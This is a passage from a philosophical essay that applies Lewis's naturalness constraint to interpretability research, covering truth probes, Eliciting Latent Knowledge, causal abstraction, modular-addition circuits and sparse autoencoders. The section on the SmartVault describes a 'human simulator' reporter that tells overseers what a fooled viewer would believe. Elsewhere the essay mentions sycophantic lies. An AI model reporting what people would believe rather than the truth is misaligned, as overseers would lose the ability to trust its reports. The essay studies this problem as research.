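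It is hard to see why Sally would be unreasonable if her concept of a game were deviant in a world she can't consider. Williams could say that people generalise about games as well as about emeralds, so the reasons for preferring green to grue carry over. But this would have to be shown separately for each concept. If naturalness acts directly, concepts have their ordinary contents in every such case simply because those contents are more natural.

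### The agent with no opinion

The direct and indirect views can give different results about the purchasing agent, although neither Weatherson nor Williams discusses such a case. An auditor who takes the direct view needs a ranking of properties. If the green and grue interpretations fit equally well, she compares their contents without consulting the agent's records again. An auditor who takes the indirect view uses a theory of good reasoning for this kind of agent to work out what it ought to expect, given that every emerald in its records was green. Both auditors will probably prefer green to grue.

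They may disagree about the interpretation on which the agent has no opinion about the unseen stones' colour and doesn't care about it. This interpretation uses no unnatural contents, so an auditor who only ranks contents has no reason to reject it. But it makes the agent reason badly by ordinary standards, because an agent with thousands of green emeralds in its records, and no blue ones, would be ignoring its evidence if it thought the stones in the crate were as likely to be blue as green.

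The agent's desires are harder to assess. On this interpretation, it wants to buy the crate whatever is inside. In a person, that desire would look as pointless as wanting a saucer of mud, but the jeweller may have built the agent to have it. An auditor can't call the desire unreasonable without a view about what reasons such a machine has.

Even the verdict about belief depends on a disputed theory of rationality. Williams acknowledges that a subjective Bayesian, who accepts any consistent starting probabilities, would deny that projecting grue is less reasonable than projecting green. For an auditor who holds this view, the tie would remain. Williams also notes that our usual theories of rationality are designed for humans, so an auditor has to defend applying them to the agent. If both auditors accept that past green emeralds are a reason to expect more green ones, they will agree about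 what the agent believes, whichever words they use in their definitions. If one rejects this, showing him that "green" has the shorter definition will help only if he has a reason to let the length of definitions guide his expectations.

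## Can naturalness settle what a language model believes?

Suppose the two auditors stop comparing definitions and look inside the purchasing agent, which runs on a language model. They show it thousands of statements and train a probe on its activations. The probe finds a signal that is high for true statements and low for false ones in every test they run. The obvious conclusion is that a high signal means the agent takes the statement to be true. But the auditors could test only statements whose truth they already knew, and other meanings fit the same results:

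- This is true.
- People would call this true.
- This is true if people could check it, and otherwise false.

A statement meets the last condition if it is checkable and true, or uncheckable and false. The condition is built like grue, with "checkable" in place of "observed". Researchers who study probes worry about similar rivals. Lewis and his successors didn't write about probes, so applying their standards to this signal extends their views.

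### Which meanings can tests rule out?

Popular falsehoods, such as that humans have exactly five senses, are enough to test whether the signal tracks popular opinion or truth. It might instead track what experts would say. To test this, the auditors could put good fakes in a display case, give the agent the invoice showing they are fake, and ask a panel of jewellers to identify the stones through the glass. If the jewellers call them emeralds and the signal for "these are emeralds" is low, the signal isn't tracking the jewellers' opinion. The remaining suggestion is that it tracks what people would say if they knew everything, but that never differs from the truth, so there is no disagreement between the two interpretations to settle.

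The grue-like condition looks harder to test, because it differs from truth only where nobody can check. Suppose the vault holds two stones that nobody will ever see, each either green or blue. The signal is high for "the first stone is green", low for "the second stone is green", and low for "both stones are green". The table shows what the agent believes under each interpretation.

| Statement | Signal | If high means "true" | If high means "true if checkable, otherwise false" | If the colours are exchanged |
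|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first stone is green | High | The first is green | The first is blue | The first is blue |
| The second stone is green | Low | The second is blue | The second is green | The second is green |
| Both stones are green | Low | They are not both green | They are both green | They are not both blue |

In the fourth column, the agent believes that the first stone is blue and that both stones are green. Reversing truth and falsehood does not preserve the logic of "and", so a few compound statements are enough to make this interpretation inconsistent, without anyone opening the vault.

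The interpretation in the last column avoids the problem by exchanging colours instead of truth values. Under it, a statement that an uncheckable stone is green means that the stone is blue, and vice versa. Everything else stays the same. This is Lewis's exchange of worlds again, so no combination of "and", "or" and "not" can distinguish this interpretation from the ordinary one, and the auditors have a real tie between the two.

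### Where the standards of naturalness agree

The ordinary interpretation has the shorter definition, which counts in its favour. The exchanged interpretation needs definitions of green and blue, and also a definition of what people could check, which would have to mention people and their instruments. An auditor could make the exchanged interpretation's definition the shorter one only by using a vocabulary designed for that purpose, which nobody would otherwise have a reason to use.

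Weatherson's E-naturalness and Williams's substantive rationality give the same result, for the same reasons that they favour green over grue. But the three standards may measure much the same thing, so their agreement is less impressive than it would be if they were independent. E-naturalness is itself a claim about what it is reasonable to project from the evidence, and Williams thinks that natural properties are the ones we have most reason to generalise about.

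Brevity of definition and reasonable projection from examples can favor different interpretations when the choice is between truth and popular opinion. "People would call the stones green" takes longer to define than "the stones are green" because it adds people and their speech. But a model trained on text has seen a great many examples of what people write, and it can reasonably project from those too. What it would be rational for the model to track depends on its goals. A model that aims only to continue a document as its author would have has good reason to represent what the author would say, whether or not it is true.

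Auditors should therefore run the tests before appealing to naturalness. If they weigh naturalness against fit, as Lewis did, they might dismiss high signals on a few popular falsehoods as the agent's mistakes, because truth is the more natural content. They would then miss it if the signal was actually tracking popular opinion. Using naturalness only to break ties avoids this error.

### Probes that found something else

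Probes have often turned out to track something other than truth. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt a method that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had published earlier that year. They trained probes on LLaMA 30b's activations for labelled statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies. On scientific facts, a subject left out of the training, the probes were 81% to 83% accurate, depending on the layer.

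They then negated the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to 37–41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised it to only 53–60%. The probes had apparently learned something that correlates with truth in simple affirmative sentences.

Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that could have produced the good early results, including being true and commonly believed, true and verifiable, or true and written in the style of Wikipedia. Better data would rule out some of these, but researchers can label only statements whose truth they are sure of, so they can't rule out every property that involves being easy to verify. Some labels are also wrong. Azaria and Mitchell's data included "humans have five senses" as a true statement, and a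 probe for what textbooks assert could score better on such examples than a probe for truth.

A method that needs no labels might escape this problem. Collin Burns and colleagues proposed one in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and make two texts from it, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". The probe gives the first text a number p⁺ between 0 and 1, and the second a number p⁻. Training adjusts the probe to make this quantity small:

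[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its denial should. The second prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 for every claim. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* defends the method by arguing that few other features in a language model are likely to be consistent in the way truth is.

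Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy this test perfectly. For any such feature, such as whether the question has an even number of letters, let p⁺ be 1 and p⁻ be 0 when the question has the feature, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two numbers always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so both terms are 0.

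Their second theorem takes any probe and any set of questions, and replaces p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ on those questions. The first term becomes [1 − p⁺ − p⁻]², which equals its original value. Farquhar and colleagues correct the formula for the second term so that it treats high and low numbers alike, and with that correction it is unchanged too. By choosing which questions to reverse, we can turn the probe into a detector of anything we like without worsening its score.

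This is close to Lewis's result about fit, since both show that a formal constraint leaves the content open. But Lewis's rival interpretations agree about everything observable. Two of these probes can give different answers to the same question, so a labelled example could separate them. The theorems also don't show that training would find the strange probes. Whether it would depends on which features are most prominent in the activations and on details of the training.

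Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. In one, they randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of prompts containing film reviews. The unsupervised methods had been good at telling positive reviews from negative ones, but their accuracy fell to chance, and many of the probes detected "Banana" perfectly instead. In another experiment, the prompt stated whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's.

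Even this description may be wrong. As Farquhar and colleagues point out in a footnote, the prompt gave Alice's verdict and then ended with "positive" or "negative". The probes might have been detecting only whether the same word occurred twice. Repetition is much simpler to define than somebody's opinion, so definition length would favour it. A test would be better evidence and easy to run, for example by having Alice say that she loved the film. In another experiment, Alice's opinion had to be inferred from her dislike of capitalism. When the text was about a company, almost half of the probes trained by Burns's method still followed her opinion.

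### Is there a general signal for truth?

Later work has found real signals with a structure like grue's. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They trained the simplest probe on statements like "The city of Paris is in France". In layers 4 to 10 of a 32-layer Llama model, it classified nearly all such statements correctly and nearly all negated ones incorrectly. It gave low scores to true negations like "The city of Paris is not in Australia" and high scores to false ones.

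We could describe this signal as meaning "true if affirmative, otherwise false". More simply, we could say that it registers whether the city and the country go together, and ignores the word "not". The simpler description fits the same pattern and also explains why an early layer might carry the signal, since the model would need to compare the places before it could apply the negation. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the truth has not yet been computed in these layers. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe works on both affirmative and negated statements. A preference for natural contents helps here by suggesting a hypothesis about the signal that researchers can test.

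Truth signals also depended on the task and the prompt. Probes trained on simple facts did much worse on statements that required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A probe trained on these harder statements did fairly well, so the activations contained information that the simpler probe missed. For simple facts, asking the model whether a statement was correct changed the activations so much that a probe trained on the new activations had a direction almost unrelated to the original probe's. Poulis and colleagues caution that the harder statements were also longer and that larger models may behave differently.

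A model can have a general truth signal even if probes trained on one domain fail on another. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying and colleagues studied five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) and sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to match the user's opinion. Probes trained on factual truth failed on sycophantic lies, and the reverse was also true. Yet a single probe trained on all the domains together worked well, so the narrower probes had missed a general signal. The model may also have narrower signals, since the general probe's success doesn't rule them out.

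Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, criticise the assumptions behind existing probes and propose one that sorts statements into more than two classes. This matters for the vault because a probe that outputs only "true" or "false" cannot show that the agent has no opinion about the stones.

### Do standards for belief do the work of eligibility?

After their negative results, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out what an internal state would have to be like to count as a belief. They propose four requirements, all of which are matters of degree:

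- accuracy: the state should mostly be right about things the model is in a position to know;
- coherence: it should obey logic and probability, cover compound statements, and stay the same when a sentence is rephrased;
- uniformity: one method of decoding should work across subjects; and
- use: the model should rely on the state, in the way we rely on beliefs, to produce its output.

Accuracy can't distinguish the ordinary interpretation of the vault signal from the exchanged one, because the two agree about everything anyone can check. Lewis's version of charity might, since it depends on what the agent's evidence makes it reasonable to believe. Herrmann and Levinstein consider requiring reasonable beliefs instead of accurate ones, but reject this on practical grounds, because it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should believe after reading most of the internet, and because true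 beliefs explain its success better than reasonable ones do. Those are good reasons to use accuracy as the test, but doing so removes the part of charity that could have broken the tie.

Coherence rules out the crude grue-like condition, as the two stones showed, but not the exchange of colours. Herrmann and Levinstein recognise that many things besides belief are coherent, and give truth at some other possible world as one example. The exchanged interpretation is of this kind, because under it each statement is true or false according to how things are at the actual world's partner.

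Uniformity comes closest to eligibility. Suppose a model stores truth values along one dimension of its activations but reverses the direction for some subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein count this as two ways of decoding. By that standard, an interpretation is less uniform than the ordinary one if it takes a high signal to mean "true" for checkable statements and "false" for uncheckable ones.

Goodman's argument about vocabulary applies here too. Call a statement "chrue" if it is checkable and true, or uncheckable and false. Someone who starts with this word can say that a high signal always means "chrue", and that the ordinary interpretation changes between checkable and uncheckable statements. The natural reply, that being true is the same thing in both domains and being chrue is not, relies on a judgement about which contents are really alike, which eligibility was supposed to supply.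 Uniformity therefore relies on naturalness. Herrmann and Levinstein need not deny this, because they require uniformity for a practical reason, which is that a representation scattered unpredictably around the network would be no use to us.

Testing whether a model uses an internal state requires experiments on the network. In one imaginary example, a model knows that umbrellas keep people dry and advises someone to take one in the rain. If researchers push its internal state for that fact towards falsehood and it recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence that it was using the state. Such an experiment could expose a "Banana" detector, because altering the detector shouldn't worsen the model's advice about rain. But it couldn't show whether a high value of the vault signal meant green or blue, because altering the signal would change the agent's purchases in the same way under either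 interpretation.

### When the simpler reading is the wrong one

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a case in which preferring simplicity could be dangerous. An AI system guards a diamond in a building called the SmartVault. Part of the system, the predictor, takes a proposed plan and predicts what the camera will show. Under some plans, the camera might show the diamond in place when it is actually gone, for example if a robber put a screen in front of the camera. The predictor must have registered the screen somehow, since it predicted the picture correctly. The problem is to train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal state.

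People can supply correct answers for simple cases, where they understand what happened. At least two reporters would pass this training equally well:

- The *direct translator* finds whatever represents the diamond in the predictor's state and translates it into human terms.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that answer.

The direct translator corresponds to "this is true" and the human simulator to "people would call this true". The two disagree only when a person would be fooled, which is when we most need the truth. If the people who label the training cases ever make mistakes, the human simulator will fit the labels better.

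Breaking the deadlock by rewarding the simpler reporter would favor the human simulator once the predictor is detailed enough. A translator has to deal with all the concepts the predictor uses, so it becomes larger and slower as the predictor's picture of the world becomes more detailed. A human simulator needs only the video, the actions and a model of how people draw conclusions, and none of these grows with the predictor. Similarly, in Williams's Pythagorean worlds, extra layers of physics lengthened the ordinary interpretation but not the arithmetical one.

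Christiano and colleagues try other penalties and find a counterexample to each. One penalises reporters that rely on the later stages of the predictor's computation. The translator can stop once the predictor has worked out the theft, whereas the simulator seems to need the whole video. This penalty can fail if a competent robber rigs the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can tell. The predictor can then compute that people will believe the diamond is safe before it computes whether the diamond is safe. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers a proposal to reward reporters for more varied answers. A human simulator could satisfy it by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that fit the video.

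Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about checking a reporter's answers for suspicious patterns across many inputs. But they suspect that some cheating strategy would always pass, because consistency doesn't seem to determine the truth without some bias towards simple explanations.

Lewis's constraint measures the simplicity of the content that an interpretation assigns, whereas the penalties measure the simplicity of the program that reads the predictor's state. The content "a person watching the video would believe that the diamond is there" is longer than "the diamond is there", because it includes the shorter content and adds a person, a video and a belief. So the human simulator can have the shorter program even when the direct translator assigns content with a shorter definition.

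That doesn't support Lewis's view, because definition length doesn't show which reporter the training produced. If it produced a human simulator, its "yes" should be interpreted as saying that a person would think the diamond was safe. An interpreter who insisted on the more natural content would take the answer as an honest report about the diamond. The two reporters behave differently when someone tampers with the camera, so they are not tied. Researchers could tell them apart by staging a theft that would fool the usual labellers, although nobody could stage every trick that a very capable system might find.

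### One degree of belief, many answers

The studies of probes look for belief inside the network, whereas Smolin and Wilder (2026) look for it in behaviour. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, they ask whether a single number, inferred from some of a model's answers, predicts the rest. If it does, describing the model as having a degree of belief is at least useful.

They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, in three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment had the higher average result. Each area had 500 cases, and each model gave 16 answers per case. One was a numerical probability, two were ratings on five-point scales, and thirteen were decisions, such as whether to screen the patient or accept a bet.

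Smolin and Wilder assume that each case has a hidden number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. For every decision,

log-odds of saying yes = α + β × (log-odds of z),

where α and β can differ from one decision to another, but β is always positive. A higher degree of belief must therefore make "yes" more likely. Without such a restriction, a single number could encode almost any behaviour, and success would mean little. To fix the scale of z, they assume that the probability a model states is on average equal to z.

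They then used the probability answers to predict the decisions, and vice versa, for cases they had not used to fit the formula. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Predictions for weaker models were much worse. Predictions for the most capable models also stayed accurate in new areas and with new ways of describing the same choice. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions.

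For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were more easily influenced by wording, and often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently. Two runs of the same model on the same case could reach different beliefs. In two models that Smolin and Wilder examined more closely, about half of the variation in stated probabilities within a case depended on the reasoning the model had already written. An interpreter who uses charity should therefore count that reasoning as part of the evidence for that run.

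These results are good evidence that capable models have something stable enough to interpret, at least in one-off decisions of this kind. They satisfy much of what an interpretationist asks for, but they don't establish what z is about. Smolin and Wilder call z the model's degree of belief that the patient has kidney disease, which assumes that the model's words mean what ours do. z might instead be a degree of belief that a doctor would diagnose kidney disease. Testing the model on patients whose disease doctors usually miss would help to separate these two interpretations.

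Testing such patients would not distinguish the ordinary interpretation from one that swaps illness and health for people nobody will ever test. The swap leaves all 16 answers and every prediction unchanged. The statistics show that a single quantity lies behind the answers, but the ordinary choice of content still depends on naturalness or on standards of good reasoning.

### Writing and acting

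Levinstein and Herrmann observe that we can often infer a person's beliefs from what she does. Someone who keeps investing in the stock market presumably thinks it will rise, even if she never says so. A language model that only produces text gives us far less evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein add that we usually measure a person's confidence by offering her bets, but a model can't collect its winnings and may not want them. These points apply more to a chatbot than to the purchasing agent, which spends real money.

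The difference matters for Weatherson's argument from action. Daniels's walk to the fridge made sense only if he had learned where the beer was. A text-only model takes no such action. When it writes "The beer is in the fridge", we can say that it has a belief about beer, or that it believes people would write those words at that point and wants to continue the text as they would. We could also explain the purchasing agent in the second way, but we would have to give it a stranger desire, saying that it buys emeralds because it wants to do whatever people would describe as a good purchase.

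Lewis's proof shows why action helps. The interpreter can exchange two worlds only if the subject's evidence and behaviour are the same in both, and there are fewer such pairs when the subject can perceive and do more. For a model that receives and produces only text, the paired worlds can differ even in things that people see every day, as long as the text is the same.

For example, in a world where most people favour their left hands and the English word "right" means left, libraries could contain the same sentences as ours. A text-only model that writes "most people are right-handed" might believe that most people favour their right hands, or that they favour their left hands and "right" is the word for left. Left is as natural as right, and the text supports both beliefs equally, so definition length, E-naturalness and substantive rationality all fail to break the tie. A robot with a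 camera could see which hand people wrote with, so its evidence would rule out the interpretation that swaps left and right.

The history of the text could also help, since Lewis's interpreter knows the subject's physical history. The people who wrote the training data used "right" for the right-hand side, and they could see which side that was. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to photocopying a biography of Shakespeare, where the copied name still refers to the poet because a chain of causes connects it to the biographer's use of the name. They think this explanation fails when a model invents a new name for a new object, since no earlier writer used the name for that object. They treat such cases as evidence that models have beliefs and intentions of their own.

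For ordinary words like "right" and "green", the causal chain is a better guide than naturalness to what a model's words refer to. It is less clear whether the causal chain also settles what the model believes. It does not help with the sealed crate, because everyone who wrote "green" while looking at an emerald was also looking at something grue.

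## Can a model's internal workings break the remaining ties?

The purchasing agent's evidence, its behaviour and the history of its words fit the belief that the unseen stones are green and the belief that they are blue equally well. The remaining possible tie-breaker is the machinery that produces the behaviour. Lewis didn't expect machinery to settle every case, since he thought that a person's brain might favour neither adding nor quadding. Researchers can now study a similar case, because they have analysed the internal workings of neural networks that add.

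### Opening the calculator

In Kripke's original 1982 version of quaddition, "quus" gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Someone who has never added a number as large as 57 now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. Her earlier answers all fit both addition and quus. A sceptic suggests that she has always meant quus by "plus", and so should have answered 5.

Suppose we have two calculators instead of a person, and both have handled only small numbers. One adds digits and carries, while the other first compares each number with 57. We could tell them apart by opening them, although typing in 68 + 57 would be quicker. Sums too long for the calculator's memory are harder, because the calculator gives no answer to check. We can say that the carrying calculator adds, and that its memory is just a limitation, only if we have already decided which function it is supposed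 to compute. As Kripke objected, the machine itself only does what it physically does. Asking the calculator's designer only moves the question to the designer's intentions, and nobody designed the procedure inside a trained network.

The mechanism still gives us some reason to prefer addition, because the rule for quus includes a comparison with 57 and nothing in the carrying calculator corresponds to that comparison. The strength of this reason depends on when a part of a machine counts as corresponding to a step in a rule.

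### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add modulo 59, where the numbers run from 0 to 58 and then start again. Clocks work the same way with 12, so a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. Researchers can test all 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions, which rules out any quus-like function that differs from this addition only in untested cases. Two networks that answer every question correctly might still use different methods.

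These networks usually place the numbers around a circle. The number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/59 and k is the number of places from 0 to 1. Zhong and colleagues distinguish two ways of adding a and b.

The *clock* method adds the two angles. To do so, it has to multiply, because cos(wa + wb) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb. The *pizza* method finds the midpoint between the two points. Pairs with the same sum have midpoints along the same line through the centre, so the network only needs to work out which pair of opposite slices the midpoint is in. This takes absolute values but no multiplication. The methods give a possible answer c these scores:

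clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The correct c normally gets the highest score under either method. The extra factor in the pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is zero if a and b are exactly opposite. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums are 8 and 10. Networks compensate by using several circles with different values of k. In one pizza network, a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three circles gave 91.4%.

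In that network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%. A network with more flexible attention (the component that combines information from different inputs) seemed closer to the clock method. Its score for the correct answer depended much less on the difference between a and b. The two networks gave the same answers, but their scores and internal workings suggested different methods.

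### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later disputed this in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, which treats the clock and the pizza as versions of one procedure based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. For example, suppose a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists. Since 59 is prime, a network can't split the problem exactly this way. Instead, each group of neurons narrows the answer to numbers that are close together on its circle, and combining several circles leaves only one number.

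Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and deny that the networks differ in the way Zhong and colleagues thought. They downloaded the original trained networks and studied whole groups of neurons together. The inputs to these neurons formed a filled disc in both the pizza network and the supposed clock network, which is the shape midpoints would form. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same pattern. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice.

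Even when researchers have every weight of a tiny network, they can disagree about which algorithm it runs, partly because they disagree about how much detail an algorithm includes. McCracken and colleagues point out that two programs can carry out the same search procedure but store their data differently. Someone who wants to know whether a network and a person add in the same way has to choose a level of description first, and the weights don't determine which one.

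### What are the numbers?

Chalmers separates algorithmic interpretability, which asks what procedure a system runs, from representational interpretability, which asks what its internal states stand for. Suppose everyone agreed that a network uses the pizza method. We could still reinterpret its symbols so that each symbol t stands for 2t modulo 59 instead of t. "3" would then stand for 6, "4" for 8 and "7" for 14. When the network answers "7" to "3 + 4", we would take it to be saying that 6 and 8 make 14, which is also true. This works for every sum because

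2a + 2b = 2(a + b).

The reinterpretation changes no weights or activations. The circles don't favour the ordinary interpretation either, because neighbouring numbers on a circle are often not consecutive. Three circles in one network had k = 17, 3 and 44, so each put the numbers in a different order. McCracken and colleagues use a relabelling of this kind to make neurons from different circles comparable.

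We would normally say that the network adds the ordinary numbers because the people who made its training data meant those numbers by the symbols, but that reason comes from the network's history rather than its mechanism. Modular addition is unusually symmetrical, and most subjects can't be relabelled so neatly. But Lewis's exchange of worlds gives the purchasing agent's beliefs a similar symmetry, and there we can't use history to choose between the interpretations.

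### Testing a match by intervention

Causal abstraction is an attempt to define when a network implements an algorithm. A researcher describes the algorithm as a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones, and proposes a map between the network's activations and these variables. She then makes matching changes to the activations and the variables and checks whether they still agree.

For example, suppose the answer to a four-item task is "yes" if the left pair and the right pair both match, or if neither does. One algorithm computes L, whether the left pair matches, and R, whether the right pair matches, and then compares them. L is true and R is false for A, A, B, C, so the answer is "no". L is false for D, E, F, F. The researcher runs the network on A, A, B, C but replaces the activations that supposedly carry L with those from D, E, F, F. In the algorithm, L and R are now both false,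 so the answer should change to "yes". The more often the network's answers change as the algorithm predicts, the better the algorithm matches the network.

Networks often spread information over many neurons, so the researcher transforms the activations, makes the replacement among the transformed numbers, and then reverses the transformation. The definition of causal abstraction requires the transformation to be reversible but doesn't require it to be simple.

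Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this makes the test far too easy. If a network solves a task, then any algorithm for that task matches it, given four further assumptions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are;
- every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart;
- in every layer, some pattern of activations would produce each possible output; and
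- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

Roughly, if every input produces a distinct pattern in the network, a complicated enough map can do nearly all the computation itself by acting as a giant lookup table. It can identify the input from the pattern, work out what values the algorithm's variables would have, and, after a replacement, choose a pattern that makes the network give the required answer.

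Experiments showed that computers can find such maps in practice. On the task with four items, Sutter and colleagues got scores above 80% from untrained networks with random weights. They also tested language models on sentences in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm, which has one intermediate variable for the order of the names, matched untrained models perfectly.

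### Are simple maps more eligible?

To permute an interpretation, Putnam exchanged objects one for one and adjusted the predicates to compensate. Sutter and colleagues similarly transform activations one for one and adjust what counts as each variable. The researcher uses the map to decide which change to the network counts as a change to L, so interventions don't give causal abstraction a clear advantage, even though they test causes and not just patterns. A permuted interpretation can likewise reinterpret the word "causes", as it can "natural".

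Researchers usually avoid the problem by allowing only linear maps, such as rotations of the activation space, because the triviality result doesn't apply to them. In Lewis's terms, this is an eligibility constraint, since it rules out complicated maps even if they pass every test. Sutter and colleagues don't discuss Lewis, but they see that the restriction needs a justification. In one of their language models, a linear map's score rose as the model learned the task, while a complicated map scored almost perfectly throughout. They are inclined to take this as support for linear maps, but say they can't formalize the intuition. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself did on the task, so even they may learn part of the solution.

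A better defence is that a typical layer begins by multiplying activations by a matrix of weights, which is a linear operation, so it can use linearly stored information directly. This also helps with a problem familiar from Goodman, that whether a map is linear depends on the coordinates, much as whether a definition is short depends on the vocabulary. If we transformed the activations non-linearly and adjusted the later layers to compensate, the network would compute the same function, but linear maps would become non-linear. The network's structure gives us a reason to prefer the original coordinates, because its weights multiply the activations in those coordinates.

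That defence justifies preferring linear maps, but not ruling out others. A network has many layers and could use several of them to decode something complicated, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some information is stored non-linearly. Another safeguard is to test a map on new material. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the complicated map scored poorly. This is a good way to expose a lookup table, but it can't separate two interpretations of the agent that also give the same results on all new material.

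### Forty-five thousand explanations

Restricting the maps doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute this, such as "A or B, and not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

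They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that give the right answers on their own, and then for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation. They found 85 circuits with an average of about 536 readings each, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also started from just two algorithms and looked for places where the network might implement each one. In intervention tests, 159 matches scored perfectly, including some for both algorithms.

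Larger networks had far more explanations. The table gives the median number for each method as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five.

| Method | Two neurons per layer | Five neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Find a circuit, then interpret it | 38 | 910,000 |
| Choose an algorithm, then locate it | 8 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match by the other method. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four operations. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 circuits in its last few layers alone.

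The problem may be smaller than the figures for circuits suggest. Running part of a network alone shows that the part is sufficient, but not that the whole network relies on it. The intervention tests avoid this weakness because they change activations in the complete network, and they still left many matches.

Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity would help, and ask why one explanation should be rejected in favor of another because it includes one more neuron. Williams has a reply in the case of meaning, since on his account the simplest interpretation that fits is correct because it is the simplest. This reply is less plausible for circuits, because which neurons produced an answer looks like an ordinary causal fact, and the simplest account of it could be false.

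They also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics make the same predictions but seem to describe different things. Perhaps it is enough for an explanation to let us predict and control a network. That would be enough for an auditor who only wants to forecast the purchasing agent's orders, but not for one who wants to know whether the agent is right about the vault, because that depends on which colour it believes the stones are.

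This research is far from that question, as one of its counting rules shows. Méloux and colleagues count two readings as the same if they differ only by swapping 0 and 1 in an intermediate step. The swap is trivial in logic, but if 0 and 1 were the agent's states for blue and green, one reading would give the agent a true belief and the other a false one.

### The model's own vocabulary

The auditors still need a language in which to measure the length of definitions. Besides English and the language of fundamental physics, they could consider the system's own vocabulary. If a model builds its representations from a set of basic features, the auditors could define contents in terms of those features and count how many each definition uses. They would then have to discover the right vocabulary instead of choosing it. Researchers already look for such features, but for other purposes.

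Single neurons make a poor vocabulary because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore use *sparse autoencoders*, which are small networks trained on a model's activations. An autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions, d₁ to dₘ, and, apart from a constant, approximates each pattern of activations x as a sum:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ.

The dictionary usually has many more directions than the pattern has numbers. Training rewards the autoencoder for making most of the f's zero, so only a few directions are active for any one piece of text. Researchers guess what each direction stands for by looking at the texts that activate it.

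In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) say that a canonical vocabulary should be unique and complete, and that its items should be atomic, meaning they don't break down into simpler ones. They compared autoencoders of different sizes, mostly trained on the small language model GPT-2. Adding some directions from a larger dictionary to a smaller one improved the smaller one's approximations, so the smaller dictionary had been incomplete.

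The larger dictionaries weren't atomic. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first, and it split many of them into parts. A direction for Albert Einstein split into several, including ones for scientists, famous people, Germany and words that begin with a capital E. This happens partly because training rewards describing things with fewer directions. A model that stores three colours and three shapes needs only six directions, but a dictionary with nine, one for each combination, can describe a blue square with one direction instead of two. If the auditors took such a dictionary as canonical, they would treat "blue square" as basic and have to define "blue".

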